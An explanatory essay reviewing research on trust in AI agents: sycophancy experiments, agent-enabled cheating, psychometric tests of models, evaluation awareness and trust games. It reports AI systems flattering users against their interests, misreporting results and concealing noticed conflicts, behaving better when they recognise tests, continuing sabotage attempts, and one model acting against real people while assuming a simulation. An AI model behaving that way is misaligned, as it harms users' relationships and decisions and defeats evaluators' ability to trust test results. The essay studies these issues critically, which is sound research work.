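Real cases already resemble the die-roll results. German petrol stations have come under scrutiny because their pricing software appeared to move prices in step with nearby competitors. But such cases don't show what the owners would have done without the software. It may also be hard to tell from the logs what someone intended. As Rahwan points out in the interview with the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, a request to maximise profit looks the same whether the person meant it innocently or as a hint to cheat.

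A company that makes tax or expense software could avoid this problem by randomly assigning customers to three groups. One group would enter each claim themselves, another would approve explicit rules for an agent, and the third would only ask the agent for the largest refund. Auditors who did not know which group a claim came from would check a random sample against receipts and bank records. If 5% of claims are false in the first group and 7% in the third, auditors would need to check about 2,200 independent claims in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

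To find out whether the dishonesty comes from customers or their agents, the company could have half the agents ask customers in plain words to confirm every doubtful claim. If customers withdraw most of these claims, they either didn't know about them or were unwilling to make them openly. A short, anonymous survey about what customers had expected the agent to do would help distinguish between these explanations. If customers confirm the claims, the agent's vagueness did not cause them to cheat.

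The study should last at least a year, because over time people might become more careful after an audit, or they might learn which wordings produce the largest refunds. The researchers should measure both the number and the percentage of false claims, since someone who files ten times as many claims through an agent can do more damage without becoming less honest.

Researchers should test cooperation separately, in a market where the same people deal with each other repeatedly. They could randomly vary whether buyers learn that a seller's agent wrote the messages, then record completed deals, complaints and whether the buyer returns. If buyers who know about the agent are less cooperative at first but not after several good deals, the reaction that Dvorak and colleagues found is probably due to unfamiliarity. Researchers should also tell some of the uninformed buyers about the agent afterwards.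 If those buyers then cooperate less with every seller, including sellers who write their own messages, secret delegation does harm that a single game can't measure.

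## Does agreeable AI win trust at the cost of relationships?

An AI that talks only to its user can still change how that user treats other people. Suppose a man quarrels with his brother about money and asks a chatbot whether he went too far. If it tells him he was right to stand up for himself, he may trust the chatbot more and be less likely to call his brother. Researchers use the term sycophancy for an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user more than is warranted. The main evidence that sycophancy harms relationships comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, March 2026).

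### How often AI takes the user's side

Earlier researchers had mostly measured sycophancy as agreement with false claims, such as that Nice is the capital of France. This measure misses replies that flatter users by contradicting them, as when a chatbot answers "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you." Cheng and colleagues therefore measured approval of the user. For 11 models and three sets of queries, they took the replies that clearly approved or clearly disapproved of what a user had done or planned to do, and calculated the share that approved.

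| Queries | Number | People approved | AI approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Reddit posts whose authors readers had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a signature | 6,560 | – | 47% |

The Decoder describes one of the Reddit posts, in which someone had left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors to such parks are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

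The paper's headline result is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to mean 49 percentage points, because the gaps in the three sets were 48, 51 and 47 points, an average of 48.7. For general advice, where the human rate was 39%, a relative increase of 49% would put the AI rate at only 58%.

The rates leave out noncommittal replies, so for a typical model the figure for general advice is based on only 885 of the 3,027 queries. The 0% for Reddit comes from how the researchers chose the posts, and doesn't mean that no reader took the poster's side. The researchers submitted the paper in October 2025, so newer models may flatter more or less than these did.

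### What approval did to people in a conflict

The researchers ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants to find out how flattery affects people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a Reddit dispute, without knowing the readers' verdict, and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an approving or disapproving AI in an eight-turn live chat. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after approval than after disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.

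| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Would ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People felt 25% to 62% more in the right and were 10% to 28% less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The effects were smallest in the real conflicts, which are the best guide to ordinary life. The 10% fall in willingness to make amends in those conflicts implies that the average went from about 4.9 to 4.4, still above the midpoint of the scale. Most people probably still leaned towards making amends, but less strongly.

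One possible reason for these effects is that approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. The effects were also stronger among people who thought their adviser was objective, and participants often described the flattering AI as "fair" or "honest".

### Why tone and labels did not help

The first two experiments also tested whether changing the presentation would weaken the effects. In one, half the replies were warm and human-like and the rest neutral and machine-like. Tone made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship, so a company probably can't solve the problem by making its chatbot sound less friendly.

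In the other, AI wrote every reply, but participants were told that the reply came from either a person or an AI. Their moral trust was 1.09 points higher when the reply was labelled as a person's, but approval affected their judgement about as much under either label. People trusted the AI advisers more in the malaria charity experiment, but those advisers wrote their own messages, whereas here only the label differed.

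Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested stronger labels in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. All 2,610 participants talked to a flattering AI about a real conflict, and some saw a banner above the chat. A banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no measurable effect. Adding "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong" lowered moral trust by 0.18 standard deviations and willingness to return by 0.15, but had no reliable effect on whether people felt in the right or wanted to repair the relationship.

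The researchers conclude that warnings change what people think of the AI but not how much it influences them. Their evidence is stronger for willingness to repair than for feeling in the right. The most severe warning, which also mentioned harm to relationships, lowered the AI's perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's sense of being right by 0.09. These effects are almost the same size, though only the first was statistically significant. The same warning lowered moral trust by 0.16 but changed willingness to repair by only 0.01.

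### When user ratings reward flattery

These results are a problem for anyone who uses ratings to judge whether an AI deserves trust. Suppose that users are in the wrong in 30% of the disputes they describe, and that they rate an adviser 6 out of 7 when it agrees with them and 5 when it doesn't. An adviser that always judges correctly will average

0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 = 5.7

An adviser that always agrees will average 6, although it is wrong 30% of the time. If users are in the wrong 60% of the time, the honest adviser's average drops to 5.4, while the agreeable adviser's stays at 6. So the agreeable adviser's lead is greatest among the users who most need correcting.

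Developers train models partly on what users prefer, so ratings like these can make the current model look good and the next one more flattering. A more detailed trust questionnaire wouldn't fix this, because flattery raised both performance trust and moral trust. Users may not learn from experience either, because bad advice about a relationship is harder to notice than a wrong flight booking. If the man never rings his brother, he won't find out how the call would have gone.

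In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people had short conversations with three unlabelled AIs. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which AI they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the one that agreed. These people were more likely than those who chose a different AI to say their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. A company that released the most popular version would therefore be selecting for how understood people felt.

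Cheng and colleagues infer that market forces alone are unlikely to reduce sycophancy and call for regulation, including audits before release. That may be too pessimistic, since 45% of the people in this test preferred an AI that didn't simply agree. In a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), more than a third of people who use AI companions said their bot agreed with them too much. Some users would evidently welcome more honesty, but developers won't learn this from ratings of single answers. Developers could ask users again a month later, or ask outsiders who have heard both sides of the dispute.

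### Criticism of the experiments

Shaoshuai Meng questioned the comparison with people in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter published in Science in July 2026. In passages quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Meng points out that people flatter each other too, and that highly rated comments from strangers may not resemble real social life. The man's friends might well have taken his side against his brother. Meng also warns that a less agreeable AI might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

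In a reply also titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues argue that no single human baseline is right, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, sometimes all at once. They chose people with no stake in the dispute because many users expect AI to be neutral. Their results also held when they used the judgements of paid online workers instead of Reddit's. They accept that nobody knows whether close friends would differ more or less from AI. This is a good but partial answer, and the three experiments don't depend on the baseline, since they compare people who received different responses.

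A more serious problem is that the experiments compared approval only with disapproval. If people in the live chat would have rated themselves 4.7 for being in the right without talking to anyone, approval might have raised this to 5.2 and disapproval lowered it to 4.2. But if they would have rated themselves 5.2 anyway, approval had no effect and disapproval caused the whole difference. The experiment would give the same result in both cases, but approval would have made people more self-righteous only in the first. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

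Later evidence strengthens this doubt. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared a flattering AI with a neutral one. After one conversation about a conflict, people who used the flattering AI blamed the other person no more, and considered that person's perspective no less, than people who used the neutral one. The Science paper instead measured whether people felt in the right and wanted to make amends, so this result doesn't contradict it. But it suggests that some of the effect in that paper may have come from the criticism.

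Outsiders also hadn't judged who was right in the real conflicts. Some participants may have been entirely in the right, and for them the approving AI was correct and the disapproving one was unfair. The live chats therefore show that an AI's stance influences people, but only the imagined disputes show it moving them away from what most outsiders thought.

The researchers also did not observe whether anyone made up with the other person. Their closest evidence came from letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. After a disapproving reply from the AI, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an approving one. That is a large difference, but apologising in a letter written for a study is much easier than making a real apology. The claim of "dependence" in the paper's title similarly rests on participants trusting the AI and saying they would use it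 again, but people might say the same of any good service.

Sorting replies into approval and disapproval also misses much of what good advisers do. A friend might say "I can see why you were angry, but you owe him an apology", which supports the person without approving of the act. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) proposes grading replies on five levels, on the grounds that validation is a problem only when excessive. Researchers could use such a scale to look for replies that keep most of the comfort and do less harm, which would partly answer Meng's worry about empathy.

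### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

A single conversation may have little lasting effect, especially on people with friends who will tell them they are wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues tested repeated conversations over three weeks, randomly assigning 1,364 US adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations on personal topics, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, chosen because thoughtless approval could do harm.

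People with the flattering AI were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Their preference for friends and family over the AI as a source of advice was also 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group. They felt only 0.13 points more understood by other people than by the AI, compared with 0.56 points in the neutral group.

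Ibrahim and colleagues think this happens because the AI raises the standard by which people judge each other. A friend needs the background explained and may be tired or disagree, while the chatbot seems to understand at once. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to a flattering AI expected it would take more effort to get a friend, partner or relative to understand the same problem. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough.

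The effects were small, and some of the feared ones did not appear. The flattered group spent as much time with other people, and felt about as understood by them, as the neutral group did. They were no less humble about their own opinions, and their emotional well-being did not differ. The satisfaction result came from an exploratory measure, so it needs replication, preferably by a different team, since Cheng and Lee worked on this study too. People without an AI answered surveys only at the beginning and end, so the weekly results can compare the two kinds of AI with each other but not with having no AI.

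Three weeks is also too short to show whether people would tire of the flattery or come to rely on it. The chatbot forgot each conversation when it ended, and Ibrahim and colleagues expect that products with long memories could make people feel understood even without flattering them. In Stanford's account of the Science paper (2026), Cheng worries that people will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations. Testing that would take years, and researchers would have to observe people during disagreements as well as ask about them.

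### Companionship and loneliness

Surveys cover many more people, but they can't separate the effects of AI from the reasons people turn to it. Between May and August 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion, and that they reported more loneliness than the rest. Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?* reports that their odds of high loneliness were about 70% higher after adjusting for other factors.

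Higher odds of 70% do not mean that 70% more of them were lonely. If 25% of those who don't use AI for company are very lonely, the corresponding figure for those who do is about 36%. Among 1,000 young people, of whom 330 use AI this way, the numbers would be:

| | Very lonely | Not very lonely | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI as a companion | 119 | 211 | 330 |
| Don't | 167 | 503 | 670 |

In Gallup's data, 36% of people who use AI are very lonely, compared with 25% of those who don't, and 42% of very lonely people use AI, compared with 30% of everyone else. AI may make people lonely, lonely people may seek out AI, or something else, such as moving to a new town, may cause both. The numbers fit all three explanations, and Gallup's researchers say they can't tell which is right.

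The 33% figure may also be too high or too low, because participants in 14 of the 16 countries came from non-random online samples, according to Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026). AI companions also don't necessarily flatter their users. To learn whether flattery matters, researchers would have to compare lonely people who use agreeable companions with equally lonely people who use more candid ones, ideally assigning them at random.

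### Would the same happen with agents that act?

Most of this evidence concerns chatbots that discuss personal problems. An agent could make the harm worse by removing a chance to reconsider. A man whose chatbot approves of his anger still has to write to his brother, and may soften as he writes. If he tells an agent to "sort this out with my brother", it could send a cold message in his name within seconds. He could also avoid asking what it wrote, much as people avoid specifying the methods a dishonest agent should use.

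However, users can often check an agent's results. If an agent praises a bad travel plan and the user then misses her connection, the praise won't win her trust. Flattery may therefore win less trust for an agent that books trains than for one that answers personal messages or reports on the quality of its own work.

Researchers could test this by giving people one of three equally skilled agents for several months. When the user is about to make a mistake, one agent would carry out the instruction and praise it, one would carry it out without comment, and one would object first. A fourth group would have no agent. The tasks should include some with visible results, such as travel, and some that affect other people, such as replying to a neighbour's complaint. With about 400 people in each group, the study could usually detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the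 effect on social satisfaction.

The researchers should record both how much people say they trust the agent and which actions they let it take without asking. If people give the flattering agent more freedom even after its mistakes have cost them money, they trust it more than it deserves because of the flattery. If they give it more freedom only when they can't see the results of its actions, better feedback may be enough to correct the problem.

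The researchers should also ask the neighbour about the relationship, because a user who feels well supported by his agent may not know that his neighbour has stopped answering his messages because of it. If both sides consent, the researchers could compare how often disputes ended in an apology or an agreement, and whether the two were still on speaking terms months later.

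## Do tests made for people measure anything in an AI agent?

An AI that flatters people can earn high ratings from them without deserving their trust, so testing the AI itself seems better. Many researchers do this with questionnaires, games and dilemmas that psychologists and economists designed for people. An AI model will respond to them, but a test that measures honesty in people may measure something else in a model, or nothing in particular.

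This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property its users say it measures. Researchers can't observe honesty directly, so they infer it from things they can count, and that inference can be wrong even when the count is perfect.

### From a concept to a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that social scientists have dealt with this problem for over fifty years, in measuring such things as ideology and democracy, and that AI researchers should learn from them. They separate four levels of measurement. For an agent that books flights, the levels might look like this:

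| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Concept, with all the meanings people give it | Honesty |
| Definition | The agent tells its user about every booking error it notices |
| Instrument | 100 simulated bookings with a planted wrong date, and a rule for what counts as telling the user |
| Score | The agent told the user in 92 of the 100 |

Writing the definition down separately lets people who know nothing about software argue about it. A traveller might object that an agent is also dishonest if it hides a commission, which this definition ignores. Wallach and colleagues say that AI researchers often go straight from the concept to the instrument. Two well-known tests for stereotypes, for example, came with only broad definitions, so the workers hired for them had to decide whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

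The name of a test can therefore mislead. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty by whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy and stays the same when the model reviews its answer. A model could have this useful property and still misreport die rolls for its user, as GPT-4 did.

Researchers can check a test by seeing whether its scores correlate with something unrelated to the property it is meant to measure. Wallach and colleagues cite evidence that some models' scores on mathematics tests are correlated with how often particular numbers appear in their training data. If a model could reason about arithmetic, its accuracy should not depend on whether it has seen 24 more often than 37. Researchers can also check whether scores agree with other good measures of the same property, and whether they predict what a system does outside the test.

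### A good score for the wrong reason

Suppose two agents take the booking test. One checks each date and reports 80 of the 100 errors. The other checks nothing but ends every message with "Please check the date, as I may have got it wrong." The second agent scores 100% and looks more honest.

The testers can easily find the fault by adding 100 correct bookings and counting a needless warning as a failure. If the careful agent gives no false warnings, it gets 180 out of 200 right (90%), while the agent that always warns gets 100 (50%). In ordinary use, where wrong bookings are rare, a user of the agent that always warns would learn to ignore the warnings, as operators ignore an oversensitive alarm.

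Even the careful agent's score is hard to interpret. It may have lacked the skill to find the 20 errors it didn't report, or it may have noticed them and kept quiet. The testers could check by asking it separately whether each date was right. If it can spot only 82 of the errors, it reported nearly everything it could notice, but if it can spot all 100, it concealed 20. This matters in practice because the models that cheated in Ozer and Nti's programming experiment usually noticed the conflict in their instructions but seldom reported it.

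The problem is older than language models. Cherep, Singh and Maes describe simulated robots whose controllers could only switch fully on or fully off. These controllers scored as well as conventional ones on standard tests, although such jerky control can damage a real robot.

### Wording, memory and repetition

Small changes to a test can change a model's behaviour. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, had GPT-4 decide how much of $10 to send to another player in a trust game. It sent $0.55 more when they said the player was a woman than when they gave no gender, and $0.21 less when they said the player was a man. Gender also tells the model something about the player, and some people would react to it too. But a researcher who happened to write "she" instead of "he" in the instructions would have measured noticeably more trust.

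Sensitivity to wording matters most when comparing agents. If one agent refuses harmful requests 90% of the time under one wording and 70% under another, and a rival refuses 80% under both, the tester's choice of wording determines which agent scores higher. *AI Behavioral Science* recommends publishing a sensitivity profile, which shows how far a result moves across many paraphrases and formats. This is easier to do for an AI than for a person, who can sit through only a few versions of a question before getting bored or catching on.

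A model's training data may also include the test. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models and four widely used psychological questionnaires. The models could recall the questions accurately, identify how the answers were scored, and adjust their answers to reach a score that the researchers requested. This doesn't prove that models adjust their answers without being asked, but a good score can't rule that out. New questions would solve the problem of memorization, but they would not help much if a model can still tell which answer makes it look good, which is easy with a question like "Do you lie to get what you want?"

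A model can also give different answers to the same question because it usually picks its words partly at random. Han and colleagues therefore collected 27 answers to each question, running each combination of three system prompts and three randomness settings three times. That is enough to estimate an average but too few to detect rare behaviour reliably, since 27 independent runs have a 76% chance of missing a harmful answer that a model gives 1% of the time.

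Han and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions reduced the variability of their answers by 40% on a standard personality questionnaire and by 45% on one about self-control. A model may give steady answers because it has learned to describe itself the same way every time, however it behaves, so steadiness alone doesn't show that it has a real personality.

### Do models act as they answer?

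Han and colleagues compared 12 models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology. One task was a card game that measures risk-taking. In another, a model answered a moral dilemma and could change its answer after a user disagreed. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% expected by chance. One large model, Qwen 235B, did clearly better than chance, at 82%.

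The researchers also told models to play an agreeable character. The models then described themselves as much more agreeable but gave in to users barely more often. A company that writes "you are honest and careful" into its agent's instructions may likewise change how the agent describes itself without much effect on how it behaves.

Some of the same researchers later argued that this test had been unfair, because broad personality traits predict particular actions poorly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 11 models about the specific behaviour to be measured, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in this card game. In people, stated intentions like these correlate with behaviour at about 0.47. The table shows the average correlations for the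 models when the questions and the task were in the same conversation and when they were in separate ones.

| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty (matching confidence to accuracy) | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

When the models answered the questions and were tested in the same conversation, their answers predicted their behaviour about as well as people's do on average, leaving out implicit bias. Broad personality questions still predicted almost nothing. For sycophancy, the link between answers and behaviour disappeared when the model could no longer see its earlier answers. The models described themselves in much the same way in both conditions, so their behaviour had changed. Answering the questions had apparently led them to act on their answers, so a tester who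 asked about sycophancy and then measured it in one sitting would have created the agreement between the two.

The implicit bias results are odder, because models whose answers expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias made more stereotyped associations. Kocielnik and colleagues regard this as expected, since people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. That may be right, but an explanation that fits even a correlation of −0.66 is hard to refute. A company that relied on a model's self-reports could therefore choose the more biased version.

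Honesty is the encouraging case, since a correlation of 0.53 accounts for about 28% of the variation in behaviour. However, these correlations come from comparing each model with itself under different settings, so they don't show whether someone choosing an agent could use a questionnaire to find out which of two models is more honest.

A questionnaire that works for one model may not work for the next. When the questions and task were in one conversation, the overall correlation was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku but −0.53 for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two models differ in size as well as age, so the gap isn't purely the effect of a new release. But anyone who had tested the questions on one model and then used them on the other would have concluded the opposite of what was true. When the questions and task were in separate conversations, only two of the 11 models still had a clearly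 positive correlation.

A company can also change a model without changing its name. *AI Behavioral Science* suggests repeating a fixed set of tests over time to detect such changes, and confirming results on models whose weights are public and stay the same. Even a small change could make an earlier personality profile useless. The paper describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model further on one narrow task, and its answers to unrelated questions became broadly harmful.

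### When the subject knows it is a test

Participants in psychology experiments often try to guess what the researcher wants and behave accordingly. Psychologists call the cues behind these guesses "demand characteristics". The term comes from a classic paper by Martin Orne, which the AI paper *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites. The counterpart in AI is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour.

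Suppose a model does something harmful in 20% of real tasks of a certain kind, but in only 2% of tasks that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, its measured rate of harm will be

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%

If the next version recognises 95% of tests and is otherwise identical, the measured rate will be

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%

The developer could report that harmful behaviour had nearly halved, although users would see no improvement at all.

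Published results are already hard to interpret because models may recognise that they are being tested. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Anthropic's models would continue a sabotage attempt. Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advises caution, partly because models increasingly recognise tests. Opus 4.7 might have behaved better than the others, or it might have been better at spotting the test.

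Researchers also disagree about what evaluation awareness is. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites researchers who ask whether it is only sensitivity to format. For example, a model might be more cautious with multiple-choice questions without recognizing that it is being tested. Researchers could rewrite ordinary requests in the format of a test, and tests in the style of ordinary requests, to see whether the model responds to the format or to being tested.

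A human participant who suspects that an experiment isn't real can usually do little damage by acting on the suspicion, but an agent with internet access can do a great deal. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, studied a model that had acted against real people during a test. AISI (2026) says that no harm resulted. In simulated replays, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were part of the simulation. It also often took the action in situations where, when asked separately, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

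Asking a model whether an action is harmful shows at most whether it can give the right answer, not whether it will act on it. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to take its situation for a simulation. This seems right. A human participant who gives a stranger an electric shock because he thinks the machine is fake may be harmless outside the laboratory, but a model that wrongly treats its surroundings as fake could make the same mistake while working for a customer.

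### Trust games without money

Economists use trust games because players have something to lose. Xie and colleagues asked GPT-4 to play them as 53 invented characters, each with a name, age, job and background, and compared its choices with those of people in earlier studies. In one pair of games, the first player could send some of $10 to a second player, who could return money in one game but not in the other. In another pair, the player chose between a fixed sum and a 46% chance of a better result, which depended on another person in one game and on a gamble in the other.

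| | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Sent when the other player could return money | $6.9 | $6.0 |
| Sent when the other player could not | $6.3 | $3.6 |
| Took the chance on a person | 72% | 54% |
| Took the chance on a gamble | 21% | 29% |

GPT-4's choices differed in the same direction as people's in both comparisons, and Xie and colleagues conclude that its trust closely resembles human trust. But the sizes of the differences suggest that most of GPT-4's apparent trust in this game was generosity, or an imitation of it. When the second player could not return anything, people sent 40% less, but GPT-4 sent only 9% less. The chance of repayment therefore explains about $0.60 of what GPT-4 sent, which is less than the $0.76 difference between what it sent to women and to men.

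More capable models resembled people more. When pairs played the game over several rounds, people usually kept the amounts fairly steady. GPT-4 did so in all 16 groups and the weaker GPT-3.5 in 7 of 16. This could mean that human-like trust comes with greater ability, or that GPT-4 had learned more about how people play the game, which economists have written about since 1995.

It is unclear what a payoff means to either model. A student who sends $10 and gets nothing back loses real money, but GPT-4 never had the money and couldn't have spent it. If trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, as Mayer and colleagues define it, the model has nothing to be vulnerable about here. The dollars are part of a story about an analyst or a nurse, and the model's choice shows what it predicts such a person would do.

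Researchers could give the payoff some meaning in at least two ways. The model could play for a person who keeps the winnings, as ChatGPT did in an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues. The amount sent would then show how much risk the agent takes with that person's money, which is useful to know whether or not it counts as trust. Or researchers could replace money with something the agent needs. They might allow it 100 web searches to finish a task and let it lend some to another agent that promises to share its results. If it lends too many to an unreliable partner, it will fail the task. Researchers would only have to assume that developers trained the agent to act as if it wants to succeed, not that it actually does.

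Plebe (2026), in *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models*, notes that economists dispute whether trust games measure trust or only attitudes to risk and expectations of repayment. Instead of using money, she had 19 models decide whether to entrust tasks to particular agents in simulated workplaces. The models then read how the agents had done. She also gave the models a 12-item questionnaire on their propensity to trust others, with statements such as "It is easy for me to trust others."

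The models' questionnaire scores were generally high and did not predict whom they trusted with tasks. Llama-2-7B reported a low propensity to trust but delegated generously in every setting, even to agents that had done badly, while Qwen2.5-7B reported a high propensity to trust but delegated cautiously. Plebe suspects that the scores were high because developers train models to endorse statements that sound kind, including statements about trusting people.

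More capable models, such as GPT-4o-mini, adjusted their decisions to evidence of an agent's competence, and models did this better when they had a memory of how each agent had performed on each kind of task. This is much the same quality that Lee and See called specificity in people's trust. It also matters to users. If an agent booking a woman's flights passes the job to a cheaper agent, she depends on the first agent's judgement of the second, which she probably doesn't know exists. The collaborators in Plebe's scenarios were simulated, though, so her results show whether a model uses evidence it is given, but not whether it would look for any.

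### Can simulated people replace participants?

If models can imitate people, researchers could use them in place of participants. Holme and Tsvetkova describe early computer models of people, including simulations of American presidential elections and of a "neurotic patient". Language models make such simulations much easier, because a researcher can describe a person and ask the model what that person would do. *AI Behavioral Science* puts the cost of a simulated interview at a few pennies.

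According to *AI Behavioral Science*, suitably instructed models have reproduced people's survey answers and the results of some classic experiments. In one project, models' predictions of how experimental treatments would affect people correlated strongly with the actual effects. The models were better at ranking the effects than at estimating their sizes, which they systematically overestimated. A researcher with ten possible warning labels and money to test three could still use such predictions to choose which three to test.

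Gui and Toubia found that when they told a model a product's price was high, it responded as if competitors' prices were high too. A shop might want to know what will happen if it raises the price of a kettle from £20 to £30 while its rivals still charge £20. If the simulated customers respond as if every kettle now costs about £30, most of them will keep buying, and the shop will raise its price and lose real customers to its rivals.

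Trust researchers have many chances to make the same error. Suppose a researcher tells simulated users that an agent makes mistakes in 10% of bookings instead of 2%, and their trust falls. The model simulating them may have inferred that the 10% agent is an early prototype, that its maker is careless, or that the trips were complicated. Real participants make inferences too, but a researcher studying people needs the inferences that people make. The paper suggests asking the model what it assumes about everything the researcher left out, which would at least reveal the worst cases.

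Simulated samples also often vary less than real ones, which is a particular problem for studies of reliance. If half of real users rate their trust in an agent at 2 out of 7 and half at 6, a simulation in which everyone answers 4 has the right average but leaves out both the people who would refuse to use the agent and those who would let it do anything.

Simulating more people won't correct any of this. A survey of 100 people can estimate a percentage to within about 10 points. Simulating a million people can reduce that margin to 0.1 points, but if the model's answers differ from real people's by 10 points, the estimate will still be off by about 10 points.

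Simulated people are therefore useful for planning trust experiments but can't yet replace human participants. Most of the successes come from surveys and simple games, where researchers already had human answers to compare with. No such data exists yet for how people will treat a new kind of agent after months of use, so no model can have been trained on it. That behavior also depends on boredom, habit and deadlines, which simulated people lack unless the researcher adds them.

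### Prediction as the standard

People who defend psychological tests of AI can accept nearly all these criticisms. They can point out that tests of people are also sensitive to wording, that people lie on questionnaires too, and that nobody has seen a personality trait in a brain. Psychologists keep using such tests because the scores help predict what people do. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a model "really" has the trait. *AI Behavioral Science* describes an inferred objective as a compact summary of behaviour that yields testable predictions about new situations. Plebe likewise treats propensity to trust as a pattern in delegation and takes no position on whether models have mental states.

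This is a good standard, and it avoids a debate that experiments can't settle. It is harder to meet than it looks, because the predicted behaviour has to be new. The always-warning agent's score of 100% would predict its score on another 100 faulty bookings, but would be worthless to a user. Prediction counts for much more when the task, wording and format all differ from the test and nothing suggests to the agent that it is being tested.

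For example, researchers could give 30 agents a short honesty test and publish a forecast of which ones will most often conceal mistakes from their users. Auditors would then check the forecast by looking for concealed mistakes in records of ordinary work that users had agreed to share. The forecast should be more accurate than one based only on each agent's maker and general ability, since otherwise the test adds nothing. The same test, unchanged, should also predict which agents released later will conceal mistakes most often.

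How strong the correlation needs to be depends on what people want to do with it. If scores and behaviour both follow a bell curve, the chance that the higher-scoring of two agents is also the better behaved is

½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

where r is the correlation and the angle is in radians. At r = 0.2, the usual limit for broad personality traits in people, the chance is 56%, barely better than guessing. At 0.5 it is 67%, and at 0.8 it is 80%. A correlation of 0.5 might be enough for choosing an agent to sort photographs, but few people would want to choose one to manage their pension on odds of two in three.

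With 30 agents, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. They would need more agents if many ran on the same few models, because agents that share a model would tend to behave alike. The closest result so far is from Kocielnik and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.53 for honesty across separate conversations. But that result compares each model with itself, on tasks the researchers had written, and a few models account for most of the correlation.
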